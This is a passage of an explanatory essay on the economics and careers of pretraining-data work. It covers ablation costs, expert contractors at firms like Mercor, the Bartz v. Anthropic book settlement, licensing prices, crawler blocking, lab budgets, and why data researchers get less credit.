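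A bad benchmark score can lead to a longer search for the cause. Suppose a small model gets almost no questions about tables right. Someone first checks that the test grades answers correctly, then searches the corpus for pages with tables and compares the extracted text with the original HTML. If numbers in the HTML are missing from the text, the extractor dropped them, and the team has to fix the extractor, process the pages again and train another small model. Li and colleagues' experiment with table pages showed how much the choice of extractor can matter.

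Data work also includes keeping the chips supplied with data. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, slowed soon after it began because the shared storage was running out of space and had started moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. The team solved this by copying the dataset to each machine's local disks.

The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations. The ablations and debugging took about 161,000 GPU-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main training run. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about $400,000 for ablations and debugging and $690,000 for the main run, though some of the ablations tested the model's design rather than its data.

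The Olmo team organized its search for mid-training data so that people could work in parallel. Anyone with a promising collection could mix about 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, finish training a model on the mixture and compare it with a model finished on web text alone. The team then tested the most promising collections together in full runs of 100 billion tokens, because a collection that helps by itself may add little to a mixture that already contains something similar.

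These teams can be small. The FineWeb paper has eight authors, and Hugging Face credits FinePDFs to three people. DataComp-LM, which involved many universities and companies, has about 60. Author lists are only a rough guide to team size, since some authors work on a corpus for a few weeks and others for years.

### Experts paid by the hour

Far more people work on AI data through outside companies. The best-known are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit workers and sell their work to labs. Josh Dzieza followed several of Mercor's workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Most of them asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

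One of them, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the work. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her résumé, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Several hundred people were already on the project. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric listing in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was helping to train.

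Labs want rubrics to grade model outputs during reinforcement learning. No automatic test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, but another model can use a rubric to check it point by point.

Katya liked the work and the pay. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening. She signed, had a training call scheduled 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep.

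Reported pay rates can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who write rubrics and tests under non-disclosure agreements. But few people can be earning this much regularly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which would be roughly $410 million. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held for the whole half-year, the average worker earned about $525 a week, or less than 12 hours' pay at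 $45 an hour.

Other data workers earn far less. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that such piecework no longer teaches models much, and that labs now need full-time specialists who spend months building environments in which a model practices a whole job. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

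Demand for environments has grown. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs them. OOAK, a Paris startup that sells real company records for training agents, has passed $100 million in annualized revenue (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*). But hourly contractors are still in demand. Sacra, an investment-research company, estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026.

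### How little of this reaches pretraining

Most of the work these companies sell goes into post-training and evaluation. A rubric, for example, grades a model's answer, and there is no answer to grade when a model is predicting the next token of a web page. Even 100,000 expert answers of 1,000 tokens each would total only 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Vendors' growth is therefore poor evidence of how much labs spend on pretraining data.

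Some of the work does reach pretraining. Worked solutions and question-and-answer collections can go into mid-training, and human labels can train filters. *Time* reported that OpenAI wanted the Kenyan workers' labels to train a detector of toxic text, which could also remove such text from future training data.

People also influence pretraining data indirectly. Developers usually produce synthetic text with a post-trained model, so the people who rated that model's answers have influenced the text it writes. Experts who write benchmarks affect pretraining whenever a team uses those benchmarks to choose a filter. To judge ordinary web pages, however, developers now seem to rely less on people and more on language models, such as the one that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu.

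### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Pretraining needs more text than any group of contractors could write. Books are especially attractive because they are long and edited, but most recent ones aren't freely available on the web. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over how it had obtained their books.

According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021. Later that year he downloaded at least 5 million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in 2022 the company downloaded at least 2 million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror.

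In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to a few large publishers about licenses but didn't pursue the conversations. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used, for many millions of dollars. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the scans and the pirated files in what it called a central library and picked books from it for training.

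Alsup considered training, scanning and piracy separately. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, how much is copied and the effect on the market for the original. He found that training was fair use because its purpose was to produce new text, and he compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He found that scanning was also fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

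Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Alsup did find that Anthropic violated copyright by saving more than 7 million pirated books that it wouldn't necessarily use for training. He planned a trial for December 2025 to set the damages, which could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement.

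Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. Judge Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. His successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and overruled objections that the sum was too small. She awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested.

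The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers far fewer books than the 7 million pirated files because many files were duplicates and only books with a standard identifier and a timely US copyright registration qualify. The cost per pirated file was about $214. Anthropic must also destroy the files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026).

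Alsup had ruled that the training was legal, although ABC News describes the money as payment for using pirated copies to train Claude. By his reasoning, a company that buys a used book, scans it and trains on the scan would owe the author nothing. Other labs may therefore conclude that they should buy books rather than license them.

That lesson may not hold, because Alsup was a trial judge whose ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Two days after his ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on books without permission would often be illegal because the model's output could flood the market for those books. Some authors and publishers have also left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

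### What a license costs

Some copyright owners have negotiated payment in advance. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of selected nonfiction a deal under which Microsoft would pay $5,000 per book for three years of use, split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic's settlement came to $3,000 per book, less than Microsoft's offer, so it is hard to call it much of a penalty for the books it covered.

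Large collections cost far less per token. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, and in May the *Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp, which owns the *Journal*, at over $250 million. These deals can also include the right to show the material to users, so the totals don't give the price of training rights alone.

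No lab could pay book prices for the whole web. If a book has about 100,000 tokens, $3,000 a book is 3 cents a token. At that rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would cost $450 billion. Licensing can supply a valuable part of the mixture, but pretraining on trillions of tokens depends on getting most of them free or nearly free.

### A web that is closing to crawlers

Websites are making free text harder to get. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. A crawler can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows it.

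The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5 percent of the tokens in C4 and at least 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which are written for people and harder for a crawler to interpret, restricted 45 percent of C4.

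The gap between 5 and 28 percent matters more than either number alone. News sites and large forums are most likely to have the staff and the incentive to block crawlers, while abandoned pages and spam stay open. This leaves less good text for a filter to select, even if the total amount of text hardly changes.

Later counts show that blocking has spread. BuzzStream, a marketing-software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79 percent blocked at least one crawler that collects AI training data, and three-quarters blocked CCBot. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites in July 2025. These figures don't cover the same sites as the Data Provenance Initiative's sample, so they don't show how much of C4 would be closed today.

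Website opt-outs seem to have had little effect on models so far. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, including its older pages, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining data. The removal barely changed the models' general knowledge. When the team also excluded major biomedical publishers, the models did worse on biomedical questions. Models of this size can't absorb much rare knowledge, so the test may understate the loss for a frontier model.

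New Common Crawl releases will have fewer of the sources that people most want, though the old releases remain available. Open projects have the most to lose, because a university team usually depends on Common Crawl, while a large lab can run its own crawler, pay Reddit for data or buy books in bulk.

### Data, compute and salaries

No frontier lab publishes a full account of what it spends on data. Most of the available figures, collected in the table, come from leaked documents or outside estimates.

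| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total costs | $34 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Nearly $17 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI's data costs, as projected that year | About $1 billion | 2025 |
| Mercor's gross revenue from all customers | $3 billion | Annual rate, October 2026 |
| Anthropic's book settlement | $1.5 billion | One time |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | About $800 billion | Several years |

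The first two figures come from OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, as summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but it also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and much of the compute is used to serve users. The $1 billion is a projection that OpenAI had reportedly given investors by September 2025, along with a projection of $8 billion for 2030. It includes spending on human experts and reinforcement learning environments, so only part of it can be for pretraining. On these figures, data accounted for about 3 percent of OpenAI's costs.

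Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and $800 billion in compute commitments. The book settlement is about 1 percent of that cash. If the compute commitments run for ten years, they average $80 billion a year. At that rate, even if Anthropic were Mercor's only customer, it would pay Mercor less than 4 percent of what it spends on compute.

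The total for all labs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the data spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, and says that Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue in August 2025. *the invisible labor of ai*, an awards entry for Dzieza's reporting, mentions a cost of $10 billion a year. It isn't clear whether that figure is for Mercor or the whole industry, and it may be Mercor's valuation, which was also $10 billion at the time, mistaken for an annual cost. Adding up vendors' revenue wouldn't give a reliable total either, because several of them sell to customers outside AI labs.

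Staff cost much more than purchased data. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that pay for research and development staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four models, among them GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Most of the rest went to chips and other hardware. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and salaries and computing budgets have risen a great deal since.

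All these comparisons understate what labs spend on data work. Labs count the salary of an engineer who maintains a filter as a staff expense, and the chips that run ablations or generate synthetic text as compute. The "data" budget line mostly covers what a lab buys from others, so moving a project in-house can make data spending appear to fall even if the lab is doing more data work.

Data takes up a small share of a lab's budget mainly because the lab pays almost none of the people who wrote the text. Their labor is the largest cost the budget leaves out. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training corpora of 64 language models from scratch. Even with very low assumed wages, the estimate was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Nobody would commission a corpus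 that way, since much of the web isn't worth paying for and the people who wrote it had other reasons to do so.

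## Why data work gets less credit, and what that means for careers

Labs employ people to turn web pages into training text, and many in the field say this work is undervalued. They might mean that it brings less recognition than model design, that it brings lower pay and slower promotion, or that labs invest less in it than the returns justify. There is fairly good evidence about recognition in universities and at conferences, a little evidence about pay, and mostly opinion about investment.

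### Recognition in research

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews that Google researchers held in 2020 with 53 people working on AI projects in India, the United States and four African countries. The projects were in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and lending. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees described model work as the way to gain prestige, because papers about models earn citations, which help people get jobs. Improvements to data seldom earned any reward because they were hard to track.

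The team also asked what had gone wrong as a result. Of the interviewees, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", the team's term for a problem in the data that causes further problems later. One model for detecting eye disease had been trained on clean images and failed when real ones had specks of dust. Another model predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrollers disputed the predictions, and the developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

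The 92 percent figure measures how common such problems were among the interviewees, not how little credit they got for preventing them. It may not hold for the whole field, because Sambasivan and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts. Only 5 of the 53 interviewees worked mainly on language.

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) examined papers on computer-vision datasets and concluded that dataset authors favor model work at the expense of data work. This is evidence of what researchers emphasize in print, but it doesn't show how employers treat the people who build datasets.

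Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither looked at frontier labs. Later claims that data work is undervalued tend to rely on the Google interviews, so they add less independent evidence than it might seem. For example, Knowing Machines, a research project that interviewed 18 people who had built datasets, cites Sambasivan and colleagues for this claim. Its own interviews support the narrower finding that dataset creators in different fields faced the same difficulties, such as scale and lack of resources, and often learned to deal with them in isolation.

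### The NeurIPS datasets track

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a paper there can help someone get a research job. Vanschoren and Yeung write in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that in the years before 2021, the conference accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on proposing a new dataset. They blame this partly on reviewing guidelines written for papers about algorithms. Authors had to stay anonymous to reviewers, for example, which is often impossible when the dataset is already on a public website. Researchers also had a better chance of acceptance if they set a record on a well-known benchmark, which gave them a reason to keep using old datasets.

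The new track had its own reviewing criteria. In its first year, it received 484 papers and accepted 174, Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. The conference published those papers in separate proceedings, but since 2022 it has published the track's papers in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*.

Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track grew from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2024 the track accepted 25.3 percent of submissions, or about 460 papers, and the main track accepted 25.8 percent. A dataset paper now has about the same chance of acceptance as a main-track paper and appears in the same proceedings. FineWeb and DataComp-LM both appeared in the datasets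 track.

Most of the papers, however, are about testing models rather than training them. NeurIPS found that 84 percent of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced a dataset as part of work on benchmarks or evaluation, and for 2026 the organizers renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets. Training data is still eligible, but authors must now explain how others should judge models trained on it, and releasing a large collection isn't enough. The rule is sensible, and FineWeb's ablations would satisfy it. But someone who spends a year cleaning text and has no compute to test the result may have nothing to submit.

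Reviewing data is also harder than reviewing a method. The 2025 chairs noted that a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way an algorithm can be, and that a dataset for a small field may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. Reviewers' scores therefore bunched near the high end, and the chairs had to ask senior colleagues to rank the papers and explain in writing the merits of any that ranked below the average score. In a survey of 155 reviewers, 11 percent had judged the papers without looking at the datasets directly. In a similar survey of 851 authors, a quarter wanted better reviews, and one complaint was that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical impact.

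### Two views of the dataset

Attitudes among people who train language models have changed faster than the conference has. In September 2022, roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described careful data cleaning as an obsession of an earlier period. According to roon, many researchers had by then decided that scale mattered more than most other things, and they trained their models on "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet".

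This was an exaggeration even then. OpenAI had filtered and deduplicated GPT-3's web text two years earlier, and DeepMind had written the rules for Gopher that FineWeb later borrowed. But it probably describes how a lot of people ranked data work, since cleaning text seems like a chore if having more text matters more than having cleaner text.

Nine months later James Betker wrote the post about datasets quoted in the first section. Some of his evidence came from image generators. Large enough convolutional networks produced the same images as transformers, and models that build an image piece by piece produced the same images as models that start from noise and gradually remove it. He concluded that names such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude refer to datasets, not the trained parameters.

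Taken literally, this would make the people who assemble the dataset the model's main authors. But Betker's argument is about the dataset, not the work of improving it. One could agree with both writers by holding that the dataset determines everything and that the best dataset is the largest. The evidence for curation comes from experiments such as DataComp-LM's, in which changing only the filter changed benchmark scores by several points. These experiments don't show whether curation would still help in much larger runs, where Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to do better eventually.

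### Why the credit goes elsewhere

Data work gets less credit partly for historical reasons. In Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need* (2025), a podcast interview, DatologyAI's chief executive, Ari Morcos, recalls that researchers in the 2010s treated the dataset as fixed. They all trained on the same million labeled photographs in ImageNet and competed to build the best model. Kaggle contests worked the same way. This was reasonable when people had to label every image by hand, because data was scarce and somebody had looked at each example. Around 2019, developers learned to train on huge amounts of unlabeled data, most of it unchecked and much of it redundant. Choosing data then became worthwhile, but data work kept its reputation as unglamorous support work.

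Data work also gets less credit because the typical gain is small. Morcos says curation involves perhaps 50 changes that each help a little and by default interfere with one another. If each had a compute multiplier of 1.03 and they didn't interfere, all 50 together would give a multiplier of 1.03⁵⁰, or about 4.4. That is more than the 3.7 that Patel and Han measured for six years of published model recipes, but if a different person made each change, each could claim a multiplier of only 1.03.

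Most of the changes to model design that Gundlach and colleagues tested also brought modest gains. But data work has no single invention as large and as famous as the Transformer.

Small gains are also hard to attribute. Suppose ten times the compute raises a benchmark average by 8 points. A change with a multiplier of 1.03 would raise it by about 0.1 points. If scores vary between identical runs by 0.7 points, as in the earlier example, a team would need roughly 370 runs of each version for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Loss varies less from run to run, so a lab can use it to detect smaller gains, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. At full scale, the lab usually changes the corpus, the model and the settings at once.

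It is even harder to get credit for preventing a failure. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed mostly judged their data by the accuracy of the whole system, which doesn't show whose work improved it. An engineer who notices that an extractor is dropping numbers from tables may save a training run, but others will see only a normal run.

Josh McGrath, a researcher at OpenAI who used to curate pretraining data, adds in Latent Space's *State of Post-Training* (2025) that academic work succeeds when it makes a good story, and that data work often doesn't. His example is *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek on training models to solve mathematics problems. It became famous for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses fewer computing resources. McGrath thinks the more interesting part was the reward, which developers could trust because a mathematical answer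 is either right or wrong. Few people remember the paper for its account of how the lab selected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from Common Crawl.

Data work can win prizes when it comes with a theory, which is easier to explain and admire than 50 adjustments to a filter. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, which Morcos wrote with Ben Sorscher and others, won a best-paper award at NeurIPS. In an ordinary corpus, each new example teaches the model less than the one before, which is why loss falls slowly as data grows. The paper proves that, for a very simple kind of network, choosing examples so that each remains informative can make the error fall faster than the usual power law.

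Secrecy affects data more than model design. Matthew Leavitt of DatologyAI writes in *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets* that the best curation techniques remain inside large organizations with their own data teams. His company sells an alternative to in-house curation, but outsiders broadly agree that labs publish little about their data. Labs also keep many architectures secret, but when a company releases a model's parameters, anyone can work out the architecture from the files, and nobody can recover the corpus. Other developers then see and copy the designers' choices but not the data team's.

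Companies also have a legal reason for secrecy, and it applies mostly to data. A paper listing the books in a corpus is more likely to help someone sue the company than a paper describing a new optimizer. Morcos, who worked at Meta until September 2023, says that legal questions about datasets became steadily harder there and that publishing became more difficult. He says the risk was so large in some cases that only Mark Zuckerberg could approve a decision.

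The last proposed cause is that the skills are specific to one lab's pipeline. A researcher may know exactly which filters suit one company's crawl and tokenizer, but can't take the code to another company or describe it in an interview. There are only anecdotes about how much this matters, and several suggest that the skills do transfer. McGrath moved from pretraining data to post-training, and Morcos built a company that has to curate whatever data its customers bring. An older Anthropic advertisement for its Tokens team, which works on training data, also listed projects that call for fairly general skills, such as comparing the compute efficiency of datasets, running a processing job on thousands of machines and building a tool to manage ablations.

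### Pay and promotion

Job advertisements give the best public evidence on pay because companies often state a salary range. The table compares data jobs with other research jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The data jobs come from OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), an advertisement for research engineers and research scientists, and from a listing of Anthropic jobs on the website Jobera. The others come from OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) and Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, a position on the team that scales up pretraining.

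| Company | Job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pretraining data | $445,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI | Post-training for agents | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Training data | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Scaling up pretraining | $350,000–$850,000 |

At OpenAI, the lowest advertised salary for the data job equals the highest for the post-training job. At Anthropic, the two jobs start at the same salary, but the top of the range is $350,000 lower for the data job. A wide range may just mean that a company will hire at several levels of seniority. Four advertisements can't establish a general pattern, but they make it hard to argue that frontier labs treat data research as cheap labor. Contractors who write examples by the hour are in a very different position, as described in the previous section.

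Pay for data work at Anthropic has also risen. The older Tokens advertisement, which a job board had stored by September 2025, listed a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, and by May 2026 the top of the range was 47 percent higher. Salaries for AI researchers were rising in general, so the increase may have little to do with data.

OpenAI's salaries don't include equity, which can be worth more than the salary, and the company doesn't advertise how much equity comes with each job. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) reports from federal filings that OpenAI's research scientists earn between $245,000 and $685,000 before stock and bonuses. The data job's salary falls within that range, but well below what some researchers earn.

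Promotion is harder to study, because no lab publishes promotion rates by specialty. Contributor lists provide a little evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists a lead for dataset sourcing and processing among the core contributors to pretraining, next to the leads for supercomputing and optimization, so data work had a named senior role on at least one major model. The title doesn't show how much influence the person had, or whether people who do data work reach such positions as quickly as others.

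The advertisements also describe the work as important. OpenAI wants applicants to treat data quality and curation as "core research problems", and Anthropic says in an advertisement for an engineer to build its web crawler that its best models depend on having the best pretraining data. Recruiters usually make a job sound important, so the salaries are better evidence than the descriptions. But the descriptions show that both companies have permanent teams for this work and want researchers in them.

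Morcos says that industry has consistently valued data work more than academia has. But he thinks the labs' data teams put most of their effort into better crawlers and cleaner sources, and too little into working out which text a model would learn the most from, given what it had already learned. When he left Meta, he felt that the company didn't fully appreciate that problem. This is one person's account of a few companies, and the labs may have changed since.

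### Whether labs invest too little

Morcos says data is by far the most underinvested area of AI research relative to its impact. He has a commercial interest in persuading people of this, but he also left a research career to act on it.

Patel and Han's experiment seems to support him, since better corpora gave a larger gain than better recipes. But a large gain in the past doesn't show that a lab should spend more now. Suppose a lab's first $10 million of data work triples its efficiency and the next $10 million would raise it by another 5 percent. Despite data work's excellent record, the lab might do better to spend that second $10 million on something else. To show underinvestment, one would have to compare what an extra dollar now buys in data with what it buys in model design, chips or post-training, and no lab has published that comparison.

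McGrath changed jobs because he thought he could change a model's behavior by 40 percent in post-training, while staying in pretraining would let him find improvements of about 3 percent in compute efficiency. These percentages aren't measurements, and they describe different things, but the contrast explains why an ambitious researcher might leave a field that still works well.

At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would cost about $1.4 billion, so a 3 percent gain would be worth roughly $40 million, enough to pay the top salary in OpenAI's data advertisement for more than 70 years. If one more researcher could reliably find even a tenth of such a gain each year, the lab should hire that person. Finding gains reliably is difficult because someone has to test each idea, and the tests use chips that other teams also want. The same arithmetic applies to a 3 percent gain from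 a better optimizer or faster software, so it supports hiring good researchers of any kind.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a discussion with members of the GPT-4.5 team, and people sometimes cite it as proof that data had become the priority. The team members said that compute no longer limited the best models they could build, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. They estimated that language models learn from about 100,000 times as much data as people do, and expected the next period of research to consist of many improvements in data efficiency, "10% here 20% there".

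However, they mainly used "data efficiency" to mean algorithms that learn more from the same text. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the discussion, includes a remark that the GPT design is very good at using data but can gain only a limited depth of insight from it. Raising that limit is largely the job of people who design models and training methods. A shortage of text therefore makes good text more valuable, but also model design, if a better model can learn what it needs from less text.

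The discussion does suggest that small gains had become respectable. The team compared the coming work to how deep learning had become more compute-efficient over decades, through a series of modest gains. If a lab expects most of its progress to come in steps of 10 or 20 percent, a data researcher who finds a gain of that size is doing the same kind of work as everyone else.

### What a newcomer gains

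Data research is one of the few parts of frontier AI that an outsider can do cheaply. The raw material is public, and so are corpora to compare against, such as DCLM-Baseline. The six-run experiment described earlier would cost a little over $100 with 150-million-parameter models, and models of that size are usually good enough to show which of two corpora is better. A student with a few hundred dollars can therefore test an idea, publish the result and show an employer how they think. Showing that a new architecture works at large scale usually takes far more money.

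Newcomers may also face less competition from people with the right training. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that computer science courses use small, clean datasets and teach little about collecting or repairing data. The interviews are from 2020 and mostly concern other kinds of AI, but a newcomer who has found and fixed problems in a few billion tokens of web text will still have experience that coursework seldom provides.

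Data work can also be scientifically satisfying. Morcos has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent years trying to understand why some neural networks work better than others. By his count, he wrote about 30 papers that explained something about models, but only three or four that used the explanation to improve a model.

One of those projects changed his mind about what to study. He and his colleagues started a transformer with the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network, an older design for images, and let it unlearn them during training. The assumptions helped a lot with fewer than 500,000 images but were slightly harmful beyond about a million. Several results like this convinced him that with enough data, the data mattered more than the design. He decided that he could be useful by working on either faster chips or data, and he chose data because he knew nothing about hardware.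 He says that in data research, finding out why an example is useful almost always suggests a way to improve the dataset.

His route also shows that a data researcher can start a company. DatologyAI sells curation to organizations that don't have a large data team, and the founders of Mechanize sell training environments. These examples are encouraging, but people hear much more about researchers whose companies found investors than about those whose companies didn't.

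### What a newcomer risks

The most predictable drawback of data work at a closed lab is a thin public record. A researcher who spends three years on a lab's corpus may be unable to name the sources, publish the filters or say how much the filters helped. Colleagues will know what the researcher did, and their references may be enough to get a job at another lab, but a university hiring committee will mostly see a gap in publications. Someone who may want to return to academia should publish before joining a closed lab, or work on an open project such as Olmo or FineWeb, where the data team's names are on the paper.

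Acquiring data can also carry personal legal risk. The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* names Ben Mann, the founder who downloaded the pirated books. A junior engineer who did the same on a manager's instructions could also be named in court records, with much less protection. Anyone taking a job collecting text has good reason to ask who approves the sources.

A specialty can also lose value. If larger runs need looser filters, being able to pick the best 2 percent of the web will matter less than it did in 2024. Skill in choosing mixtures, deciding what to repeat and checking synthetic text should stay valuable for longer. Some data skills also carry over to post-training. McGrath, who moved there from another kind of data work, says the main innovation in post-training is in where the data comes from and how far developers can trust the reward, even though most of the papers are about optimization.

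Automation is the largest uncertainty. Agents already write filters and run small comparisons competently, and labs expect their staff to use them. OpenAI's job advertisement for similar work on images, audio and video, *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)*, lists using models to automate work among the duties. McGrath said in late 2025 that he would spend 30 or 40 minutes writing a detailed plan, and OpenAI's coding agent would then do more in 15 minutes than he could have done in a few hours. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

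When agents write the code in minutes, more of the job is deciding what to test and whether to believe the answer. Experts still judged results better than the models did in *TasteVal*. These skills are worth learning for a newcomer, but people have usually learned them by writing filters and running small comparisons, which labs now give to agents. No public figures show whether labs are hiring fewer junior data researchers as a result. For now, a beginner's safest course is probably to use agents for the code and spend the time saved reading documents, repeating runs and checking why a score changed.
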